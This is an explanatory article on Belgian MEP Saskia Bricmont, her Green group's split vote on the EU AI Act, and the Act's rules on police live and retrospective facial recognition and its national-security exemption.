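# Saskia Bricmont and the police exceptions in the final EU AI Act

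## Who Saskia Bricmont is and how the AI Act was agreed

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It bans a few uses of AI, imposes duties on more, and leaves most unrestricted. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the EU's member states agreed on it on 8 December 2023, and the Parliament approved the final text on 13 March 2024. The negotiators had fought hard over police use of AI, particularly facial recognition cameras in the street. Critics also objected to a clause that exempts AI from the Act entirely when governments use it exclusively for national security.

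Saskia Bricmont belongs to Ecolo, the Green party of French-speaking Belgium, and has been a member of the European Parliament since July 2019. Ecolo's members sit with Greens/EFA, a group of Greens, regionalists and, in the years of the AI Act, Pirate Party members. Bricmont's main committee is civil liberties, justice and home affairs (LIBE), which deals with policing, borders and data protection. In April 2024 the group's profile page, Greens/EFA's *Saskia Bricmont* (2024), listed Bricmont as vice-coordinator there. The current version, Greens/EFA's *Saskia Bricmont* (2026), lists Bricmont as coordinator, the member who leads a group's work in a committee.

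### Earlier work on surveillance

Bricmont took a strict position on facial recognition more than two years before the deal. Bricmont commissioned Greens/EFA's *Biometric & Behavioural Mass Surveillance in EU Member States* (2021), a study the group published on 25 October 2021. In the press release, which Statewatch (2021) republished, Bricmont objected that experiments with facial recognition in public spaces had gone ahead without legal authorisation. Bricmont called for a clear ban on "both indiscriminate and targeted" recognition of faces and behaviour in those spaces, along with more transparency and public oversight.

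A ban on indiscriminate recognition alone would still let police set up cameras to look for one particular suspect, and Bricmont wanted to ban that targeted use too. The final Act permits some targeted searches, so it falls short of what Bricmont asked for in 2021. This does not show what Bricmont thought of the compromise, since members often vote for laws that give them less than they wanted.

The same day, Bricmont hosted a webinar on the study with Patrick Breyer, a German Pirate Party member who coordinated the group's campaign for a ban. The webinar covered two trials, at Zaventem airport outside Brussels and at Berlin's Südkreuz railway station. Greens/EFA's *Live webinar current practices of biometric mass surveillance in the EU* lists among the speakers a representative of Digitale Freiheit, a German initiative that organised protests against the Berlin trial between 2017 and 2019.

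Parltrack's *8 Oral questions of Saskia BRICMONT* lists one entitled "Facial recognition and identification in publicly accessible spaces". Parltrack is a website that compiles members' parliamentary activity, and an oral question is a formal question that members put to another EU institution for an answer in the chamber.

Most of Bricmont's work on police powers, though, has gone into drafting other laws. One widened the mandate of Europol, the EU's police agency, covering its cooperation with private companies, its processing of personal data and its role in research. Bricmont was a shadow rapporteur, a member who negotiates a law for a political group, and Parltrack's *Activities of Saskia BRICMONT related to 2020/0349(COD)* lists 180 amendments under Bricmont's name. Some were small, such as one that replaced a reference to criminals with a reference to people engaged in criminal activities.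 The Parliament adopted the law by 480 votes to 143, with 20 abstentions, according to Parltrack.

The other law concerned Eurodac, the EU's fingerprint database for asylum and irregular migration, which national police forces and Europol can also search. Bricmont was again a shadow rapporteur, with 78 amendments according to Parltrack's *Activities of Saskia BRICMONT related to 2016/0132(COD)*. One of these, reproduced in Parltrack's *78 Amendments of Saskia BRICMONT related to 2016/0132(COD)*, reworked a passage on how Eurodac should register people who come ashore after a rescue at sea. Facial recognition needs a database to compare faces with, and Bricmont had been negotiating the terms on which police may search such databases, although neither law is about cameras.

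In 2022 Bricmont joined the Parliament's committee of inquiry into Pegasus, a spyware program that gives its operator access to the contents of a phone, and similar products. Social Europe's *Saskia Bricmont* collects articles that came out of this work, and the summary of one calls national security "the new excuse to spy on political opponents and journalists". Bricmont returned to the subject in an interview about spyware and the press in Rothe and McCutcheon's *In the name of national security*. The European Parliament's *Saskia BRICMONT* lists a contribution on 11 March 2026 to a debate on Greece and the Predator spyware. These statements are about spyware rather than the AI Act, but they show that Bricmont also distrusted governments' appeals to national security outside the argument about AI.

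### Live and retrospective facial recognition

The disputed technology is what the Act calls remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance, without their active involvement, by comparing their faces or other bodily traits with a database. Unlocking a phone with your face does not count, because you take part willingly and the phone only checks whether you are its owner.

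Live facial recognition, which the Act calls "real-time", matches faces as people pass a camera, or with no significant delay. Van Brakel, in *Will facial recognition cameras soon be everywhere in public spaces*, gives the example of police hunting a terrorist after an attack on a Christmas market. Cameras would compare each passer-by with a picture of the suspect and alert officers to a likely match while the person was still nearby.

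Retrospective facial recognition, which the Act calls "post", works on recorded footage. For example, if someone breaks into a shop at night, the police might collect the security camera recording the next morning and run the burglar's face through a database of photographs.

In a talk covered by Biometric Update's *Facial recognition use in public spaces under the microscope in EAB event*, the legal researcher Catherine Jasserand gave a reason to doubt that retrospective recognition is harmless compared with live recognition. Live recognition has to process the data of everybody in view, which in her opinion makes mass surveillance inevitable. But retrospective recognition depends on cameras that record all the time, since nobody can know in advance which footage the police will need. Jasserand also argued that the impact assessments for the Act had failed to show that public facial recognition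 was necessary, or that it worked for its stated purpose.

### How the Act sorts AI by risk

The Act mostly regulates how people use AI, with stricter rules for uses that pose greater risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The strictest rules prohibit some practices entirely. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), which summarises the adopted text, lists among these certain forms of social scoring, the untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet or security cameras to build recognition databases, and systems that infer emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons.

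The next tier is high-risk systems, which companies may sell and public bodies may use only with safeguards: risk assessment, logs of use, accuracy and human oversight. This tier includes software that filters job applications, systems that assess who qualifies for social security benefits, and systems that identify people in migration and border control. People whose rights these systems affect can complain and ask for an explanation of the decision.

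Below that, the Act mainly requires openness, for example labels on deepfakes, meaning artificial or manipulated images, sound and video. Everything else carries next to no obligations. (General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, have rules of their own.)

Zulehner's (2024) thesis on facial recognition finds that most such technologies fall near the top of this scheme, as either prohibited or high-risk. The police need an exception to use a prohibited practice, whereas high-risk systems are allowed by default and the argument is about the conditions for using them.

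### From proposal to law

The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts the proposal for an EU law of this kind. The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, then each settle on a position. Their negotiators meet with the Commission in closed talks, known as a trilogue, to agree on a common text, which both the Parliament and the Council must approve.

The Commission's proposal for the AI Act, published in April 2021, already contained a ban on live facial recognition by police, with exceptions for targeted cases. The Parliament later removed these exceptions. They were part of the original proposal, although the later protests can give the impression that governments added them at the last minute.

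Getting there took two years. On 6 October 2021 the Parliament adopted a non-binding resolution calling for a ban on automated recognition of people in public spaces, as Digital Watch's *European Parliament calls for ban on automated recognition in public spaces* reported. Two committees, LIBE and the internal market committee, worked jointly on the law itself. By the end of June 2022 they had about 3,000 amendments to consider, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, MEPs insist on importance of impact assessments*. That September the liberal group Renew backed a ban on facial recognition in public crowds. The Greens and the Social Democrats already supported one, and Biometric Update's *EU parliament majority now in favor of banning AI surveillance in public* concluded that the ban now had a majority.

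The centre-right European People's Party (EPP) still wanted the exceptions back. In the European Parliament's plenary debate of 13 June 2023, EPP members argued for them in cases of missing children, terrorist attacks and serious crime (*Législation sur l’intelligence artificielle (débat)*, 2023). Jeroen Lenaers argued that time was critical because 76% of abducted children who do not survive die within the first three hours. The figure is a good reason to act quickly, but it is weaker evidence that a face-matching camera would have found the child. Breyer replied that the exceptions were an illusion, because courts always have thousands of people on wanted lists and the cameras could therefore always stay on. Brando Benifei, one of the two members steering the law through the Parliament, defended the committees' text as a balance, since police could still search recordings after a crime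 under a judge's control.

Benifei's side won, and on 14 June the Parliament adopted its position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. According to the summary in the European Parliament's *Législation sur l’intelligence artificielle* (2023), this position banned live recognition in publicly accessible spaces without exception. It also banned retrospective recognition, unless police were pursuing serious crimes and had judicial authorisation.

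This was a negotiating mandate, and the Council did not share it. The trilogue ended on 8 December 2023 with a deal that restored the exceptions for live recognition and dropped the near-ban on retrospective recognition. The deal was a political agreement, and the negotiators and their staff worked out the legal wording over the following weeks, so anyone who praised or condemned it in December was reacting to an outline. The Parliament's two lead committees approved the finished text in February 2024.

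The plenary then approved the Act on 13 March 2024, with 523 votes for, 46 against and 49 abstentions. Compared with June 2023, the yes votes rose by 24 and the no votes by 18, while the abstentions fell by almost half. The totals are a poor guide to opinion on facial recognition because members were voting on the whole law, including its rules on hiring software and chatbots. Members who disliked the police exceptions could still vote for the Act if they preferred it to having no law.

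The Commission proposed in 2025 to simplify how the Act takes effect, and the Parliament adopted its amendments to that proposal by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*.

### Bricmont's part in the AI Act

Bricmont was the Greens/EFA vice-coordinator on LIBE, one of the two lead committees, but the group gave the job of negotiating the Act to others, chiefly Sergey Lagodinsky and Kim van Sparrentak. Parltrack's *Activities of Sergey LAGODINSKY related to 2021/0106(COD)* attributes 601 amendments to Lagodinsky. The same website lists none for Bricmont, and no role as shadow rapporteur.

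Bricmont also did not speak in the debate of 13 June 2023 or add a written statement to it. Five members of the group spoke: Lagodinsky, Van Sparrentak, Breyer, Marcel Kolaja and Alexandra Geese. Her silence shows little, because speaking time is short, most members said nothing that day, and a vice-coordinator may well have influenced the group's line in meetings that leave no public trace. But other members gave the group's speeches on the Act, so those speeches cannot be treated as Bricmont's own statements.

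Bricmont, Lagodinsky and Van Sparrentak were among 17 members, most of them from Renew, who sent a written question to the Commission on 6 November 2024, after the Act became law. In *Clarification of Article 5 of the Artificial Intelligence Act*, Hojsík, Ódor and colleagues (2024) asked whether the street in front of a school counts as a publicly accessible space when facial recognition cameras outside the school also monitor people going in. They also asked how the Commission would stop governments from using national-security claims to get around the Act's safeguards.

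## What Bricmont and other Greens/EFA members said of the deal, and how they voted

Bricmont voted for the AI Act on 13 March 2024. The European Parliament's *Minutes of proceedings* (2024) list her among the 523 members in favour. Two members had corrections noted after the vote because they had voted the wrong way by mistake, but Bricmont was not one of them.

Her reasons for voting for it are harder to establish. No statement by Bricmont on the December deal or the finished Act has been found from the months around the vote. She did not speak in the plenary debate of 12 March or add a written statement to the record (European Parliament, 2024). She may still have commented in the Belgian press or in an explanation of vote, a short text that members can file after voting.

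### Bricmont's record on the final Act

The closest thing to a comment from Bricmont is the written question of November 2024, which touches on live recognition and national security. The members who signed it were probably worried about loopholes, but they may still have thought the compromise was worth having. Bricmont was one of many signatories, so someone else may well have written it. Her vote is the only evidence of her views on retrospective recognition, the other bans and the Act as a whole.

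On 11 May 2023, the civil liberties (LIBE) and internal market committees voted on their draft of the Parliament's position, which included a full ban on live recognition. The European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2023) records 83 votes for, 7 against and 12 abstentions. Bricmont and the ten other Greens/EFA members who took part all voted in favour. Ten months later, she voted for a law that put the exceptions back. Eight of those ten colleagues did the same, while Patrick Breyer and Marcel Kolaja voted against it.

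The two committees approved the negotiated text on 13 February 2024 by 71 votes to 8, with 7 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs approve Interinstitutional Agreement on Artificial Intelligence Act*. These totals do not show whether Bricmont took part or how she voted.

### One vote on the whole law

In March 2024 the Parliament held a single vote on the whole law, including the police exceptions, so a member's vote doesn't show what they thought of any particular clause. HowTheyVote.eu's *Amendments* (2023) lists separate votes in June 2023 on several parts of Article 5, which contains the bans, and one on Article 2(3), which holds the national-security exemption in the final Act. How members voted on these can indicate their views of particular clauses.

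Members on the same side of that vote could have very little in common. Bricmont voted yes, as did Jean-Lin Lacapelle, who spoke for the far-right group Identity and Democracy. Lacapelle was pleased that police would be able to use AI to find kidnapping victims and investigate terrorist threats, and he called the left's proposals scandalous.

An abstention is just as hard to interpret. Svenja Hahn, who spoke for the liberal group Renew, abstained. She regretted that the Parliament had failed to win a ban on live biometric surveillance against the member states' resistance, but she also complained about bureaucracy and wished the law were more favourable to innovation. Her abstention therefore can't be read simply as criticism of facial recognition. Both communists and hard-right conservatives voted no, probably for different reasons.

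Bricmont's yes vote shows that she preferred this law to no law, or at least that she was willing to follow her group's negotiators. She may only have been following them, since the minutes contain 133 roll-call votes for that day, and members who have not worked on a law usually follow a colleague who has. But she could have abstained to show discontent without opposing the Act, and neither she nor anyone else in her group did.

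Members of the European Parliament were also voting on a provisional version, which the EU's lawyer-linguists had not yet corrected or translated. This has limited importance because their job is to correct the wording of a deal, not to renegotiate it.

### How the group split

According to the European Parliament's figures, Greens/EFA members voted 58 to 6 for the Act, with no abstentions and eight members not voting. The six opponents were the group's four Pirates (Breyer from Germany, and Kolaja, Markéta Gregorová and Mikuláš Peksa from the Czech Republic) and two French Greens, Benoît Biteau and Damien Carême.

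Bricmont voted for the Act, as did the other Belgian Greens, Philippe Lamberts and Sara Matthieu. Marc Botenga of The Left, the Parliament's most left-wing group, was the only Belgian to vote against it. Members of The Left voted 21 to 4 against the Act, with 4 abstentions, while few Greens opposed it.

Concern about surveillance in the group extended beyond the six dissenters. Greens/EFA's *Vote to stop a future of biometric mass surveillance in Europe*, an earlier letter, asked fellow legislators to remove the biometric surveillance provisions from another draft law. It argued that people who constantly feel watched cannot freely stand up for their rights. Breyer, Gregorová, Biteau and Carême signed it, as did Bricmont and the group's two AI Act negotiators, Lagodinsky and Van Sparrentak. They all agreed that this kind of surveillance was dangerous, but took different sides on the AI Act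 in March 2024.

The Pirates gave their reasons publicly. Biteau and Carême did not speak in the debate, and attributing the Pirates' arguments to them would be a guess.

### What the negotiators and the Pirates said

Van Sparrentak spoke for the group on 12 March and called the vote "a revolutionary step". She was proud of the limits on predictive policing, on facial recognition in public spaces and on systems that claim to detect a person's sexuality. She would have liked bans without loopholes, binding environmental standards, and compulsory testing of all large language models and image generators, not only the largest.

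Lagodinsky was more open about what the Parliament had lost, telling the chamber that the law was weaker than members had wanted and that he would have loved a complete ban on facial recognition. But he thought the law was "much better" than no regulation at all, and said that indiscriminate mass surveillance would no longer be possible.

He had sounded more triumphant in June 2023, when the Parliament adopted its own position. In Greens/EFA's *Breakthrough for regulating AI and banning discriminatory technologies* (2023), he listed biometric mass surveillance and predictive policing among the practices that the Act would prohibit, and called the bans a big win for the group. The Greens/EFA press release on the final vote described the bans more narrowly, citing "certain instances of predictive policing". In it, he conceded that the protections against facial recognition "could have been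 more robust", but said the group had still substantially improved the Commission's proposal.

In his one-minute speech in the same debate, Breyer described a Europe where police scan everyone's face to find one wanted person and a false match can get anybody arrested. Cameras would alert police to unusual behaviour, and software would flag people as lying while they talked to officials. He said the Act bans none of this for governments and instead sets out in detail how to introduce it.

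In a *Pirates* press release issued on the day of the vote, Patrick Breyer also objected that police could run facial recognition on recordings "even for petty offences". This complaint is separate from the one about live cameras, and neither Lagodinsky nor Van Sparrentak addressed it in the debate or in the group's release.

Kolaja welcomed the rules he had negotiated on e-proctoring, software that watches students during online exams and may, for example, mistake noise from a dormitory corridor for cheating. But he voted against the Act because he thought its negatives outweighed such gains.

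After the committee vote in February, but before the plenary, the European Pirate Party complained that governments had won the right to introduce mass surveillance with "defective facial recognition technology", according to Agence Europe's *European Pirate Party believes that Member States have been given too much* (2024).

Lagodinsky and Breyer contradicted each other about mass surveillance, though they disagreed partly over what the term means. If police may use the cameras only to look for particular people, Lagodinsky can fairly say that the surveillance is no longer indiscriminate. But the cameras still have to scan every face in the street to find those people, and this is what Breyer objected to. Bricmont's 2021 demand for a ban on both targeted and indiscriminate recognition would have ruled out these searches either way.

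Lagodinsky and Breyer also compared the Act with different texts. Lagodinsky found it better than the Commission's proposal, while Breyer found it much worse than the Parliament's position of June 2023. Both comparisons are reasonable, but neither is enough to decide how to vote, since members could no longer choose either text by March 2024.

Neither the two negotiators nor Breyer mentioned the national-security exemption in the debate or the press releases, but Lagodinsky and Van Sparrentak signed the later written question.

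### Accept a flawed law or reject it

The day after the deal, EDRi, a European network of digital rights organisations, welcomed some of the protections for fundamental rights but judged that the Act as a whole had fallen short (*EU AI Act*, 2023).

The best argument for accepting the Act is that rejecting it would have thrown out the ban on emotion recognition at work and in schools, the duty on some users of AI to assess its effects on fundamental rights, and the safeguards for AI in migration control, without banning any police cameras. Van Sparrentak pointed to the Dutch child benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, based partly on automated risk scores. For people in that position, rules on human oversight and explanations may matter far more than rules on cameras.

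The Parliament probably could not have negotiated a better deal by rejecting this one. Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible, told members that the final round had taken 38 hours, the longest in the history of such negotiations. Even then, the governments' support was shaky. Clark (2024), in *EU's AI Act passes crucial parliament vote*, noted doubts about French and German support before national ambassadors approved the text in early February. European elections were due in June, so a new Parliament would have had to resume the talks with largely the same governments, which had already refused a full ban.

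But Lagodinsky exaggerated when he called the alternative an "AI Wild West", because EU data-protection law already restricted police use of biometric data and would have stayed in force. Kateřina Konečná of The Left also rejected the idea that Europe had to hurry. She would rather the EU came second than tell the world that spying on citizens was acceptable.

The case for rejecting the Act is that regulating live facial recognition can make it easier to defend. Before the Act, a government that wanted to use it had to justify it under general data-protection rules, and a court might well have found that justification inadequate. With the Act in force, the same government can base a national law on the EU's list of conditions and tell critics that Europe has approved the practice. Breyer called the Act an "instruction manual". Reclaim Your Face, a coalition that campaigns against biometric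 surveillance, similarly objected in *EU AI Act will fail commitment to ban biometric mass surveillance* that the deal would set conditions for using such systems for the first time in the EU, instead of banning most of them.

This argument is stronger if you don't trust the governments that will apply the conditions. Breyer cited Hungary's government as an example. Clara Ponsatí, a Catalan member who belonged to no political group, recalled that Spain had used Pegasus to spy on Catalan politicians, and asked how anyone could believe that governments had requested the exceptions in good faith. She voted against the Act. Bricmont knew this history well from the Pegasus inquiry but voted for the Act, so distrust of governments evidently did not decide her vote.

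Breyer's list of technologies that the Act fails to ban is alarming, but a no vote would not have banned them either, which weakens the Pirates' case. To justify rejection, he needed to show that governments would use more facial recognition with the Act than without it, and neither he nor Kolaja gave evidence for that prediction in their statements. It could still turn out to be right, because some governments might never have tried live recognition without a European template, although the Act leaves each member state free to forbid it.

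Breyer had another reason that doesn't depend on the prediction. He said that defending democracy against a surveillance state was "not negotiable", which means that no amount of protection for workers or benefit claimants could make up for legalising the cameras. A member who holds that view should vote no whatever the other 100-odd articles contain. Everyone else had to weigh those protections against the harm from the cameras, as Kolaja did. On what members knew in March 2024, the case for accepting the Act looks somewhat better, because the other protections were certain to disappear if it failed, while the harm from giving police cameras a legal footing was still a forecast.

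## When police may use facial recognition, live or on recordings

The Parliament's position of June 2023 was stricter than the final Act on both live recognition and recordings. The European Parliament (2023) adopted amendments that would have banned live recognition in publicly accessible spaces for everyone. The Commission had proposed banning it only for law enforcement, whereas the Parliament's version would also have stopped a supermarket from scanning its customers. For recordings, police would have needed a judge's approval in advance, and the serious crime would have had to have happened already and be on a list in the EU treaties that includes terrorism, human trafficking and organised crime.

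The final Act again limits the ban on live facial recognition to law enforcement. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that a shop scanning faces on its own behalf to catch thieves falls outside the ban but has to follow the rules for high-risk systems. The Act lists exceptions to the ban for police, and it no longer prohibits face matching on recordings.

### Live recognition

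Under Article 5(1)(h), reproduced in RGPD's *Prohibited AI practices*, police may use live recognition in public only where it is strictly necessary for one of these purposes:

- to search for missing people, or for particular victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation;
- to prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
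- to find or identify someone suspected of an offence listed in Annex II of the Act, if national law sets a maximum sentence of at least four years for it.

Annex II covers 16 kinds of offence, including murder, rape, drug trafficking and armed robbery, but not ordinary theft. The four-year test is based on the longest sentence a court could impose, so a suspect who would probably get six months can still qualify.

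The list of 16 offences will also work differently from country to country. Legal scholars Alice Giannini and Sarah Tas point out in *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) that none of the offences has a common European definition. When they wrote, some member states defined rape by lack of consent, but France did not. Italy had not written the crimes tried by the International Criminal Court into its own criminal law, so its police could not rely on that entry on the list.

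Police need advance approval for each use from a court or an independent administrative authority whose decision is binding. That body must find, on objective evidence, that the search is necessary and proportionate, and must limit its duration, area and targets to what is strictly necessary. In an urgent case police may start without approval, but they must ask for it within 24 hours. If the answer is no, they must stop immediately and delete the data and the results. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, a case counts as urgent under the Commission's guidelines only if getting approval first was "effectively and objectively impossible".

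Before using facial recognition, police must assess the system's effects on fundamental rights and register it in an EU database. They must also notify the national data protection and market surveillance regulators of each use. The public will see little of this information. Police systems go into a closed part of the database, as Verfassungsblog notes, and the Commission's annual reports will contain only aggregated figures without sensitive operational details.

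Article 5(2) adds that police may use the system only to confirm the identity of a "specifically targeted individual". This is a real limit when they are looking for a known kidnapper. It makes less sense before a suspected terrorist attack, when they may not know whom to look for, so the guidelines relax it for terrorist threats. Giannini and Tas worry that police could then target people who are not formally suspected of anything.

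Under Article 5(5) of the Act, police may use live facial recognition only if their member state has passed a law allowing it. That law must say which purposes and offences it covers and how approval works. A member state can allow all of the uses listed in the Act, some of them or none.

These rules are looser than the June 2023 position but tighter than the Commission's 2021 proposal. The Commission's version had a three-year sentence threshold and used the longer list of offences from the European arrest warrant. It also let police in urgent cases ask for approval "during or after" the use, with no deadline. So Lagodinsky had good grounds for saying that the negotiators had improved the proposal, at least on live recognition.

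### Recordings

The rules on recordings are much looser. Article 26(10), set out on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, applies when police search for a person suspected or convicted of a criminal offence. They must ask a court or an administrative authority for approval, either beforehand or within 48 hours. They can ask afterwards without showing that the case was urgent. If the court or authority refuses, they must stop the search and delete the personal data linked to it.

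However, police need no approval to use the system to identify a possible suspect for the first time, provided that verifiable facts tie that person to the crime. In the shop burglary, police who have a recording of the burglar's face and want a name can run the face through their database without asking anybody. They would need approval later if they had a suspect and wanted to trace that person's movements through other recordings. The exception is a large one because first identification is probably the most common reason for using the technology.

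Article 26(10) prohibits untargeted use, which it describes as use with no link to a criminal offence, a criminal proceeding, a genuine threat of an offence or the search for a specific missing person. Police therefore can't identify everyone in a crowd out of curiosity. But the offence doesn't have to be serious, so Breyer was right that the Act allows these searches for petty offences.

Police must also record each use in the case file and send regulators annual reports. As with live recognition, nobody may make a decision that harms a person legally based only on a match, and member states may pass stricter laws. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*, after the 2026 amendments these duties do not apply until 2 December 2027. The ban on live recognition has applied since February 2025.

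Giannini and Tas doubt that facial recognition on recordings should be regulated more lightly than live recognition. Police have more footage to work with and more time to process it, and someone who goes to a demonstration may have to fear identification months later, so the effect on protest could be at least as large as that of a live camera. This seems right for political events, though only live recognition lets officers stop the person on the spot.

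### Did the text change after the deal?

Svenja Hahn, the Renew member who later abstained on the Act, said in early 2024 that the governments had weakened the rule on recordings after the negotiators reached a deal. According to Biometric Update's *AI Act facial recognition loopholes are an ‘attack on civil rights’*, which cites Politico, she said the early December deal had required court approval and a strictly defined list of crimes. The full text the Council had drafted by 22 December let police use facial recognition on recordings without court approval.

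The Parliament's press release of 9 December 2023 supports part of her charge. It said that police would use recognition on recordings strictly to search for someone convicted or suspected of a "serious crime", while the final Act says "criminal offence". She was also right that the final text never requires a court's approval, since an administrative authority can give it instead, subject to judicial review.

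It is less clear that anyone broke an agreement. The negotiators reached a political deal in December and left the wording for later, so the drafters may have changed a clear rule or added detail to a vague one. Either way, the final wording favoured the governments, and the Parliament accepted it in March.

### The case against the exceptions

Critics of the exceptions argue that police can only use them if the cameras and databases are already in place, and that the cameras then scan everyone who passes. They also say that the software makes mistakes that hurt innocent people, and that governments find new purposes for the equipment once they have it.

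Centre-right members' favourite example, the missing child, supports the point about equipment, because police with three hours to find a child have no time to install cameras. In a statement attached to the European Parliament debate of June 2023, Tom Vandenkendelaere, a Belgian Christian Democrat, wrote that he wanted live recognition only with a judge's prior approval and within limits of time and place. The cameras would stay up even when those limits kept the software from running.

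However, the Parliament's own position had the same weakness, because it allowed face matching on recordings of serious crimes, which also requires cameras and databases. An objection to the equipment itself applies to both live and recorded use, and Rob Rooken of the conservative ECR group opposed both in that debate.

No speaker denied that a live search scans everybody. The EPP responded by calling for judicial control. Krzysztof Hetman said that only an independent court should be able to authorise a search, and Pilar del Castillo Vera also wanted a time limit. On paper, the final Act deals fairly well with Breyer's objection that long wanted lists would keep the cameras on all the time. It requires searches to be limited to what is strictly necessary, and a court that approved permanent scanning for a changing list of suspects would not be applying that limit. But the Act sets no maximum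 duration, and a fugitive can stay at large for years, so a lot will depend on how often courts refuse requests.

The EPP's two main arguments also conflict. Jeroen Lenaers stressed the first three hours after an abduction, but in those hours police would use the urgency procedure and ask the judge afterwards. His figure of 76% of deaths within that time matches a 2006 study of child-abduction murders from the attorney general's office of Washington State. The study describes American cases in which the child was killed, a tiny share of all missing children.

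### How many alerts would be false

Breyer told the Parliament that biometric mass surveillance had never found a terrorist or prevented an attack, and that up to 99% of the people it flagged were innocent. He gave no source in his speech. A simple calculation shows how even an accurate system can produce a figure that high.

Suppose 100,000 people walk past the cameras, police are looking for 10 of them, and the system recognises 90% of the wanted people. It produces 9 true alerts and misses one person. The number of false alerts depends on the false-match rate, which is the share of the other 99,990 people whom the system wrongly matches with a wanted person. The rates below are assumptions.

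| Assumed false-match rate | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | about 1,000 | 99% |
| 0.1% | 9 | about 100 | 92% |
| 0.01% | 9 | about 10 | 53% |

At a false-match rate of 0.1%, the system wrongly flags about one in every 1,000 innocent people who pass. More than nine in ten alerts are still wrong, because innocent people far outnumber wanted ones. If nobody on the watchlist walks past on a given day, every alert that day is false.

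So Breyer's figure is possible, but only with a poor system or a very rare target. Britain's National Physical Laboratory published a test of the London police's live system in 2023. At the standard setting, the system recognised 89% of the people on its list. With 10,000 faces on the list, it wrongly matched about one passer-by in 6,000. In the example above, that would mean about 17 false alerts and 9 true ones. With 1,000 faces on the list, the laboratory put the false-match rate at about one in 60,000, or two false alerts at most in the same example.

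The length of the list therefore matters a great deal. This counts in the Act's favour, because if courts hold police to specifically targeted individuals, lists should be short and false alerts fairly rare. Police lose most of that advantage if they load every outstanding warrant into the system.

Some people may also face more errors than others. Brando Benifei told members that the technology was less accurate for women, children and people who are not white. An average false-match rate can hide such differences, so his objection could hold even if the average is low. Petar Vitanov, a Social Democrat, offered weaker evidence from a Pentagon test in which soldiers fooled an AI system by somersaulting or hiding under cardboard boxes. That system was designed to detect people, not match faces, but he was surely right that a careful criminal can avoid a camera more easily than a careless bystander.

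The Act's main protection against errors is human checking. The Future of Privacy Forum explains that two competent people must separately confirm a match before police act on it. This should catch many obvious mistakes but will do less about lookalikes, because the software tends to pick out people whom a human would also mistake for the person sought.

### Whether the purposes expand

Rooken predicted that governments would begin with terrorists and missing children, then move on to serious crime and other suspects, until everybody was under surveillance. Speeches by EPP members gave his prediction some support. Andreas Schwab said his group wanted only two exceptions, for missing children and terrorism. In the same debate, his colleague Geoffroy Didier added a third, for offences punishable by at least three years in prison. Sara Skyttedal complained that the left also wanted to stop the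 use of AI to strengthen border controls.

The group had already secured facial recognition on recordings, with court approval, in a compromise, so its new amendments on live recognition surprised other members, Agence Europe reported. The Parliament rejected all the amendments on 14 June, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, MEPs adopt their position*.

Javier Zarzalejos of the EPP objected that opponents kept bringing up China to silence legitimate concerns about security. He said that European police work under the rule of law and that his group was asking for specific exceptions. The final Act partly supports him on live recognition, because its list of permitted purposes is closed, and a government that wants to add to it has to persuade the Parliament and the other governments to change EU law. The Act has no such list for recordings, and it allows recognition for any criminal offence,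 whereas the Parliament's position had limited it to serious crimes.

### Hungary, Italy and Belgium

A law that Hungary's parliament passed in March 2025 is a harder test of these rules than the search for a missing child. It made it possible to ban Pride marches and let police use facial recognition to identify people who attend banned assemblies. Attending one is a minor offence, punishable by a fine.

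Using live recognition to identify people at a banned march is plainly illegal under the Act. They are not missing persons or terrorist threats, and the penalty for the offence is far below the four-year threshold. Police also cannot avoid the ban by waiting a few minutes before they run the pictures, because the Act treats matching "without significant delay" as live.

But police could film the march and match the faces the following week. The Parliament's position of June 2023 would have prohibited this, because attending a march is not a serious crime. The final Act is unclear, because lawyers could argue about whether a minor offence of this kind counts as a "criminal offence" in Article 26(10). If it does, police might not even need approval under the exception for first identification, because they would be putting a name to each marcher for the first time. The marchers could still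 rely on data-protection law and their right to assemble, which predate the Act. For them, the change that Hahn complained about matters more than any of the exceptions for live use.

On 30 July 2026 the lower house of the Italian parliament halted a vote on a new law on facial recognition and video surveillance after criticism from the opposition, according to Euronews' *KI-Gesetz der EU* (2026). The next day Magenta (2026) reported in *Stop UE a Italia su riconoscimento facciale* that the EU had warned that using AI to monitor citizens would break the Act.

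Italy may pass a law allowing live recognition if the law stays within the permitted purposes and includes the safeguards. The dispute suggests that requiring a national law is useful in itself, because a government must then argue for the cameras in public before police switch them on. The Act deserves only part of the credit, since the opposition in Rome stopped the vote and a warning from Brussels doesn't have the force of a court ruling.

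EU data-protection rules already required a specific legal basis in national law before police could process biometric data, but in 2024 Italy and the Netherlands had not created a proper one. Giannini and Tas fear that police could use the Act to get around this requirement, because its rules on live recognition take precedence. They see a national law passed under Article 5(5) as a possible remedy. Such a law would also give police the legal footing that opponents of the Act feared, but with conditions that a national law written without the Act might have left out.

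In Belgium, Bricmont's own country, police may use live recognition only if the federal parliament passes a law allowing it. Belgium had no such law when the European Parliament approved the Act in March 2024, and whether it has passed one since is unconfirmed. The Act would also let Belgium keep live recognition illegal and adopt stricter rules on recordings, so Belgian politicians who want the full ban that Bricmont called for in 2021 can still pursue it through national law.

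## The national-security exemption and the narrowed bans

Article 2(3) exempts AI from the whole Act, including its bans, to the extent that it is sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", as quoted by Verfassungsblog. The Act's rules on facial recognition therefore don't bind police when their use falls under this exemption. The Commission's 2021 proposal exempted only military AI. EU governments added national security in the negotiating position they adopted in December 2022.

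### What "exclusively" requires

The exemption depends on the purpose of each use, whoever the user is. Statewatch's *Automating Authority*, a report on police and border AI, points out that the police are exempt too when they use a system for national security. The same software can therefore be exempt in one use and covered by the Act in another. The purpose must be exclusively national security, so if officers scan a railway station for both foreign spies and armed robbers, the Act applies.

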